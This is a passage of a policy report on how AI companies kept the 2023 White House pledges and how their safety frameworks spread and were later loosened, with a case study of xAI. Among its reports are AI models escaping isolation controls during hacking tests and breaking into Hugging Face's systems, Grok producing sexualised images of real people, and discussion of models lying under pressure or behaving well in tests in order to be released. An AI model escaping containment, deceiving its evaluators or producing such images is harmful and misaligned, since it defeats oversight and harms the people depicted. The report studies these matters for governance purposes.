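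The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien noted this explicit focus on the frontier in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Tim Fist wrote in a 2023 comment published by the think tank CNAS that the seven companies included most of those able to build such models.

Eight more companies, a more mixed group, joined in September 2023. Cohere and Stability AI developed models, Nvidia made chips, and Scale AI supplied training data and tests. Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce mainly sold software and services. All eight signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, even if it was far behind the frontier. The text also let companies focus on the risks relevant to each model.

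Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. The French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's company xAI never joined, though both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

### How researchers scored the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight promises into 30 items, using the promises' own wording. For example, the promise about model weights becomes three items: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to the staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

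A company scored 1 on an item if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers searched blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents available by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. For items about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

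Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. That agreement rate isn't very high, since random choices between 0 and 1 would match about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises.

Every item counts equally toward a company's overall score. Seven items cover public reporting and only two cover rewards for reporting flaws, so a company that publishes a lot about its models can score well even if it offers no such rewards.

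### The best-kept and worst-kept promises

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. In the table, the figures for all 16 companies come from the study. The columns for the first seven and next eight companies show the average of the study's scores for each group.

| Promise | All 16 | First seven | Next eight | Apple |
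|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 76% | 61% | 14% |
| Study risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% | 50% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 75% | 38% | 25% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 57% | 21% | 0% |
| Help solve society's problems | 35% | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% | 0% |
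| Protect model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Overall | 53% | 69% | 45% | 13% |

The top score is inflated because eight companies automatically got full marks for having flagship models that didn't produce audio or images. The other eight still averaged about 84%, higher than for any other promise. Six of those eight helped lead an industry group that maintains a shared standard for recording where content came from, which probably made the practice easier to adopt.

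The average score for protecting model weights is inflated too. Palantir got full marks because it didn't appear to be a frontier developer. Without those marks, the average falls to 17%, the figure in the study's abstract. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for this promise based on evidence.

### Why disclosure is an imperfect measure of conduct

A company can keep a promise and still score zero on it if it publishes too little about what it did. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but got no points for red-teaming because it had not published enough about what they covered or how they worked. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing reports, so a company that published little could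 have kept the other seven.

A company can score well for weak efforts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety efforts. He found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties, citing a 2023 company document, so at least one of these assessments looks wrong. Stein-Perlman also said that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties technically met the promise but excluded important problems, such as ways to get around a model's restrictions.

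Red-teaming scores have the same weakness. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming based on a later model, o1, and the rubric had no way to score the time or effort spent on the tests.

The study also can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, observed that the companies would be red-teaming their models anyway. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they couldn't separate what it did because of the pledge from what it was already doing. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments, partly to answer this question.

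### Why the later companies scored lower

The first group averaged 69.0%, far above the second group's 44.6%. Timing is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had at least 15 months before the study's cutoff. Apple had only about five months, so its score is harder to compare.

Size alone does not explain the gap between the earlier and later companies. Apple, Nvidia and IBM joined later and are far larger than Anthropic, which had the second-highest score. Inflection, a small company that joined at the start, scored only 36.7%, about the same as the weakest companies in the second group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership earned them two of the 30 points, which accounts for only a small part of that lead.

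The rubric does suit frontier developers better. For example, to get full marks for red-teaming, Adobe would have had to test whether its image generator could copy itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some promises made little sense for some of the companies.

The rubric's focus on frontier models doesn't seem to be the main reason the first group scored higher. Six items mainly concern frontier models: three on protecting weights, and one each on testing for every listed risk, reporting tests for severe risks, and sharing information with governments. Many companies also got the points for the four items on AI-generated content automatically. Without these ten items, 20 remain, on which the first group averages 71% and the second 46%, a gap about as large as before. Some of the remaining items, such as protecting children, may still suit a public chatbot better than business software.

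Some companies in the second group seem to have adopted the practices in name only. The group earned only five of a possible 24 points for red-teaming, four of them for taking part in the same event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Only Adobe earned a point for offering a bounty, although any company with an AI product could offer one. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it had kept this promise, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems.

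The number of signatories more than doubled, but there is much less evidence that safety practices spread too. Stronger evidence would require knowing what these companies did in private and what they did before signing. It would also help to compare them with companies that never signed, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

### Whether companies kept the promises that helped them

The invented example suggests that, with nobody checking, a company would keep only the promises that were easy to meet or that benefited it. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw something like this after a year. The school's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* quotes her as seeing "some good practices towards their own products", but far too little on governance and people's rights.

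The promise to publish reports is the best test because a company can keep it only by acting in public. Four of the seven items that the reports must cover are the product's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, and inappropriate uses. Customers need this information, and publishing it may protect a company if someone misuses the product. The other three items are tests for severe risks, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, all of which could embarrass the company.

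| Type of reporting | First seven | Next eight |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the product | 89% | 91% |
| Reporting risks and test results | 57% | 21% |

The later companies described their products as fully as the first group but disclosed much less about risks. Differences between the companies' models probably explain part of this gap. Five of the first seven companies published tests for severe risks, but none of the next eight did, and their models may have had fewer dangerous abilities to test for. The groups were closer on societal risks such as bias, which weaker models can also pose. Four of the first seven published something on these risks, as did three of the next eight.

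Companies were also much more willing to join a group than to let outsiders examine their models. All 16 joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

Other results don't fit the pattern. Bug bounties help a company find its own flaws, and companies have a reason to advertise them, so Wang and colleagues were surprised that half of the signatories scored zero. Scores were also low for protecting model weights, which is clearly in a developer's interest, though companies may have kept their measures secret. Labelling AI-generated content benefits a company less obviously, but it was the most widely adopted practice, perhaps because of the shared standard. How easy a practice is to adopt may therefore matter as much as self-interest.

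None of the eight promises required a company to delay or withhold a model, so the pledges don't show whether a practice that loses a company customers can spread. In testimony to the US Senate, Harris (2024) gave a discouraging example from social media. In 2018, Facebook's owner set out to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok offered the viral videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted similar ones to win back users.

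## Company safety frameworks, copied from 2023 and later loosened

Unlike the White House pledges, safety frameworks obliged companies to hold back a model, at least on paper. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2025. This is the clearest case of a practice spreading from one AI developer to others. From April 2025, however, the leading companies began to loosen the promises in their frameworks that could have burdened them most.

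### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. Its policy was a set of if-then promises. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic described the safeguards for the first levels of danger in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify protections for models several generations away. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

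At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later made the same promise. Each was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to define those thresholds clearly enough to tell whether a model had crossed one. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

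METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the twelve companies with frameworks, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories without one.

| When they published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| By the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
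| Draft by the deadline, full version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on devices.

All twelve companies in METR's comparison had published a framework by its March 2025 update, and the December edition added no others. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had promised frameworks at Seoul, with no penalty for breaking the promise. They still had none two years later, in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of nine AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

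### What the copies kept

METR's December 2025 comparison looks for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
| Internal and external accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
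| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six frameworks have all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's has four.

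These counts make the weaker frameworks look better than they are, because METR recorded whether each element was present without grading its quality. For instance, all twelve frameworks include accountability, but METR defines that as an intention to set up oversight. The least common element matters more than it may seem to, because a company that tests a model half-heartedly can conclude that it is safe, and then none of the other promises take effect.

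Some of the thresholds are so alike that the companies must have read one another's frameworks or consulted the same advisers. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy concerned a model that could help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI's threshold refers to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", Microsoft's to someone with a STEM education, and G42's to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft also grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same scale that OpenAI used in its first framework.

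The companies agree less about which harms count. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cohere's framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, so it has little in common with Anthropic's beyond the type of document.

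Even close imitators later diverged on which dangers to track. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected that society could not be left to deal with a model able to change a whole country's mind. Google DeepMind, by contrast, now has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

There is some evidence that companies have copied safeguards as well as written frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, including classifiers that scan users' requests and the model's answers for content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar classifiers. These cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests, so using them takes more commitment than publishing a framework.

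### Why the companies copied

Anthropic credits its own example for the spread of safety frameworks, and the dates support this for OpenAI, which published its framework three months after Anthropic and five months before any company made the Seoul promise. But OpenAI already took catastrophic risks seriously, so its adoption is weak evidence that safety practices spread to less careful developers.

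The two companies were also linked through Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, and METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry. OpenAI could therefore have followed METR's advice as much as Anthropic's example, and Anthropic was following an outside proposal.

Government pressure better explains most of the later frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Companies acting only out of admiration for a rival's policy would have had no reason to wait for a summit. The earlier frameworks still had an indirect influence, since the governments at Seoul presumably asked for frameworks because three leading companies had shown that they were possible.

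Outside evaluators can carry methods from one developer to another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such access may spread good testing methods in future, but it came too late to explain the original copying of safety frameworks, for which METR's earlier role in originating the idea is more relevant.

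Laws that require frameworks now add to the pressure. Like Anthropic, OpenAI (2026) has a separate document for complying with these laws, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond what the laws require.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* took effect in April 2025 and tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold for any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

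The new version allowed an exception if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do so only if it rigorously confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level.

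The argument for this is that safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable one whose safeguards stop 40%. Serious attackers will go to the rival. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to 60%, annoy fewer legitimate customers, and argue that it had added little danger to the world.

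The conditions limit how far standards can fall, because OpenAI must keep its standards above the rival's. But in the example, the rival's 40% is now the reference point for both companies. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. And an attacker who would have given up after failing with one model now has two to try.

A clause like this could also discourage carelessness. In the first section's invented example, a firm complies with the rules if its rivals do and cheats if they don't. If rivals know this, each has less to gain by cutting corners, since the others may do the same and cancel out its advantage. This works only if rivals can observe one another's safeguards and want everyone to be careful. The prospect of OpenAI weakening its safeguards would not deter a company that sees little value in safeguards.

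### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy promised more than safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither statement made an exception for competitors' actions.

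Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Under the current version, Anthropic must delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

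Suppose Anthropic builds such a model in January, a year ahead of its nearest rival, and cannot yet show that the model is safe. Anthropic has to wait, but if the rival catches up in June, Anthropic may go ahead even if it still cannot show that the model is safe. Anthropic also commits to follow its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers follow them too, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

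Applying these conditions requires knowing a lot about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Anthropic hopes that developers who can demonstrate their safety to one another will avoid a race to the bottom, but few developers can do that yet.

One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for the change is that its thresholds did not show clearly when a model was dangerous. It had expected that they would, and that this would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial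 finished.

Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined the remaining higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

The replacement adds duties that make the procedures more demanding. Besides its regular risk reports, Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its progress on them, though the goals are not binding. If it justifies going ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and get approval from both its board and the trust that oversees the company. Anthropic also kept the earlier policy's yearly outside review, which checks whether it followed the main procedures but not whether its decisions were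 safe.

The loss of the pause commitment upset people who had relied on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers whether Anthropic broke its promises, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. Karnofsky thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

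The episode makes later promises less useful, whoever is right about this one. A rival deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's new conditional commitments knows that the company withdrew an unconditional one before it was tested.

### The frameworks in late 2026

Four companies had loosened their frameworks by mid-2026. The table gives the most recent versions. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta draw on the Future of Life Institute.

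| Company | Framework | Thresholds | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Four, ranging from help with known chemical and biological weapons to automated research | Depends on Anthropic's lead or on competitors' safeguards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; revision announced in August 2026 | High and Critical, in three areas | Safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical; adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk system |
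| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Critical levels, lower "tracked" levels, and alerts set just before the critical ones | Effectively void, according to the institute's reviewers |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Moderate, high and critical | Weaker than before, according to the reviewers |

The newer documents are stronger in some respects. Google DeepMind added the tracked levels to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, when a model crosses a critical level. Meta's first framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and its new one adds loss of control. Meta tests a model's hacking ability on simple challenges first, then on complex ones if it does well enough. But it discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and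 biological risks, so an outsider can't tell what result would make Meta act.

### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that a third-party review, the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, had found companies backing away from safety protocols.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, testing and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, judging companies against fixed standards rather than against one another. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the area scores, counting an A as 4.0.

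| Company | Overall score | Grade for frameworks | Has a framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

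The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found few numerical thresholds and little binding authority. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes.

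All twelve frameworks had promised some form of outside scrutiny, but the reviewers found that almost no company had secured a truly independent check of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their external testers, and OpenAI's testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. No company had run a controlled trial on its flagship model to see whether people with access to it did better at a dangerous task than people without it.

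The finding about pauses is well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their own documents show the changes. OpenAI weakened its pause commitment but did not void it. Eight months after the company added the clause about rivals, METR still counted OpenAI's framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

The grades are less reliable. The institute could not verify companies' claims or see how well they protected their model weights, so a secretive company may score worse than it deserves. Reviewers could weigh the same evidence differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Small differences between grades mean little, and the index's text and table even give different overall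 grades for OpenAI, one a C+ and the other a C.

Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is also a risk. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral promised a framework at Seoul and never published one.

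A public ranking works partly through embarrassment, as INPO's closed meetings did for nuclear executives. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described the participation of five leading companies as a welcome gain for transparency. Five took part again in 2026, but the four that did not had the lowest scores. Not taking part probably lowered their grades somewhat, but it also suggests that the companies with the most to improve cared least about the ranking. The institute can only publish grades, whereas INPO could make poor performers attend its meetings and raise their insurance costs.

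### Competition or unworkable promises

The companies' own statements support the view that competition pushed the leaders to loosen their frameworks. OpenAI's clause exists only because a rival might release a dangerous system. Anthropic changed its policy because it feared that careless developers would otherwise set the pace. Google DeepMind and Meta revised theirs within two months of Anthropic. The institute's reviewers complained that all the developers now excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors don't apply similar practices. If that is right, the companies copied each other in loosening their frameworks, much as they had in adopting them.

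The timing suggests that the companies influenced one another, but all four faced similar commercial pressures and new laws, so they may have reached similar conclusions separately. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a prediction of what its rivals would do. It had never paused under the old rule, so it gave up a promise rather than an established practice. It says it will maintain or improve its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

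Defenders of the revisions argue that the early promises were unworkable. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chatbots, and it could not know which tests would reveal danger or which safeguards would suffice. The trouble with biological testing shows that this uncertainty was real. The reviewers also judged Anthropic's revised framework to be the most detailed of the nine companies', which suggests that the company did more than weaken it.

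This argument explains the new thresholds better than it explains why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic may be unable to defend its model weights against the most capable states, but it can always stop training. Stopping is unattractive because other developers would continue, so the reason is again competition. The OpenAI clause is an even clearer example of competitive pressure, since it would let the company relax safeguards it had already judged necessary and feasible.

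OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 complicates this account. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also finding early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

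A leading company had slowed down without waiting for its rivals, which the pessimistic view would not predict. The framework seems to have contributed, since it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached it. But the pause was short, and it followed a break-in that had put OpenAI under heavy scrutiny. There were also doubts about whether OpenAI could carry out its framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though OpenAI told Constantin that the team remained (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

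Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. The clause about rivals will be the main part to check. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. A competitor without such monitoring saves that computing power, and if it released a high-risk model, the 2025 clause would allow OpenAI to consider reducing its own monitoring.

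By mid-2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute notes that each would do so only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

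## xAI, a late adopter under public criticism

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It makes the Grok models, which also answer users' questions on his social network, X. Fortune (2025) noted that Musk had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter rules, yet xAI adopted most safety practices later than its main rivals. xAI dates its documents, so readers can check what happened just before each change in its conduct.

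### A draft that left out Grok 4

xAI stayed out of the 2023 White House pledges but promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. xAI (2025) produced a draft dated February 10, the day the summit opened, so the deadline was very likely the cause.

Meeting the deadline required little of xAI, because the draft applied only to models "not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to a later framework, xAI (2025) said that Grok 4 began training around September 2024. Read literally, the draft therefore didn't cover Grok 4, which xAI released the following July. Most of the draft's thresholds were examples, and xAI took six months to publish an updated version that it had promised within three.

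### Rivals' researchers and the missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and reports its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even China's DeepSeek customarily published such information. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*.

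Researchers at rival companies know what safety testing involves, so their criticism carries weight, though it is easier to dismiss because they work for competitors. Their own industry had also not always followed the norm they appealed to. Fortune reported that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their cards. But xAI had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, and it didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed.

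xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on August 20, six weeks after the model's launch. With its safeguards off, Grok 4 had correctly answered 60% of the text questions on a virology test, while human experts average about 22%. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails at launch. It also says the model still answered a request for detailed instructions for making sarin about a week after the card came out, but refused soon afterwards.

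The researchers' criticism may have prompted the card, which xAI published within about five weeks, but the company was under other pressures too. The day before the launch, Grok had caused a scandal by posting antisemitic messages on X. At the end of July, xAI said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The EU's legal duties for such models began to apply on August 2.

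The card mentions customers in the EU, which suggests that European law played a part, but models already on the European market had until August 2027 to comply. We can't tell from the order of events how much the law, the criticism and the scandal each contributed.

### What xAI chose to measure

xAI (2025) published its final framework on the same day as the card. It had dropped the draft's example limits for dangerous knowledge and hacking, all of which Grok 4 would have exceeded on the tests that both documents used.

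| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 60% | None |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 87% | None |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 20% | 47% | None |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | None |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 79% | None |
| Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because xAI turned off Grok 4's safeguards for the first five tests, and the draft didn't make clear whether its limits applied with safeguards on or off. The virology limit was also for a version of the test that included images. Still, xAI removed the limits just when it had a model that scored well above them.

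The final framework had two numerical thresholds. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. The test counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

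The LessWrong post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with losing control of an AI system. It measures whether a model will lie to please whoever instructs it, whereas the greater danger is a model that has its own goals and behaves well in tests so that its developer will release it. The post also argues that a 50% limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

xAI broke the limit within about a week. It released Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes as a model for coding, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company's defence was that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be a sensible judgement about the risk, but the framework made no exception for weaker or specialised models. A threshold that a company ignores so soon after publishing it does little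 to restrain the company, so this is a clear case of hollow adoption.

The post also cast doubt on xAI's claim that its security could keep a motivated thief without government backing from stealing its models. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of user conversations. The next week, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code. When the author republished the post a week later, xAI had not replied.

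### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, 2026, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On January 14, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

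xAI had taken six weeks to publish a model card, but X changed the image tool within about three weeks. Public anger, the two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation all came before the January 14 announcement, so their order doesn't show which mattered most.

The company's safety documents had done little to prevent this. The Grok 4 card said filters rejected requests for child sexual abuse material, and the framework focused on catastrophes such as weapons attacks. xAI had also argued in the framework that running Grok on X made it safer, because the public could watch it and the company could respond quickly. In this case, the public noticed the problem only after Grok had published the images.

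### Frameworks written for California and Europe

xAI updated its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. The new version says that it complies with the law and adopts the law's definition of a catastrophe, which lowers xAI's threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also promises a review of catastrophic risks before the company uses a model extensively itself. The cause is unusually clear here, because the document names the law.

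The update kept both numerical thresholds, though the LessWrong post had criticized them about four months earlier. This is some evidence that outside criticism had little influence on the framework unless a legal deadline was also approaching. Criticism may have had more effect on specific failures that were easy to fix, such as the answers about sarin.

xAI (2026) replaced the framework again on June 30, about a month before the European Commission could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI. This version takes its four main risks from the EU code: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also fills two gaps that METR had found in xAI's earlier framework. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and says it will continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable.

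In other ways, the June version is weaker. It has no numerical thresholds, names no tests and drops the section on outside review. The table compares both versions with the frameworks of two leading developers.

| Framework | What it measures | What triggers action | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to restricted questions, and lying under pressure | Answering 1 in 20 of the questions, or lying half the time | xAI, which "may" give outside testers or governments more detail |
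| xAI, June 2026 | Four kinds of risk, with unnamed tests | xAI's judgement that a risk is unacceptable | xAI |
| OpenAI | Abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and self-improvement | A High or Critical level of ability | An internal group that leaders can overrule, and paid outside testers |
| Anthropic | Abilities ranging from help with weapons to automated research | Four written thresholds, though pausing depends partly on competitors | The board and trust for some decisions, and a yearly outside review of procedure |

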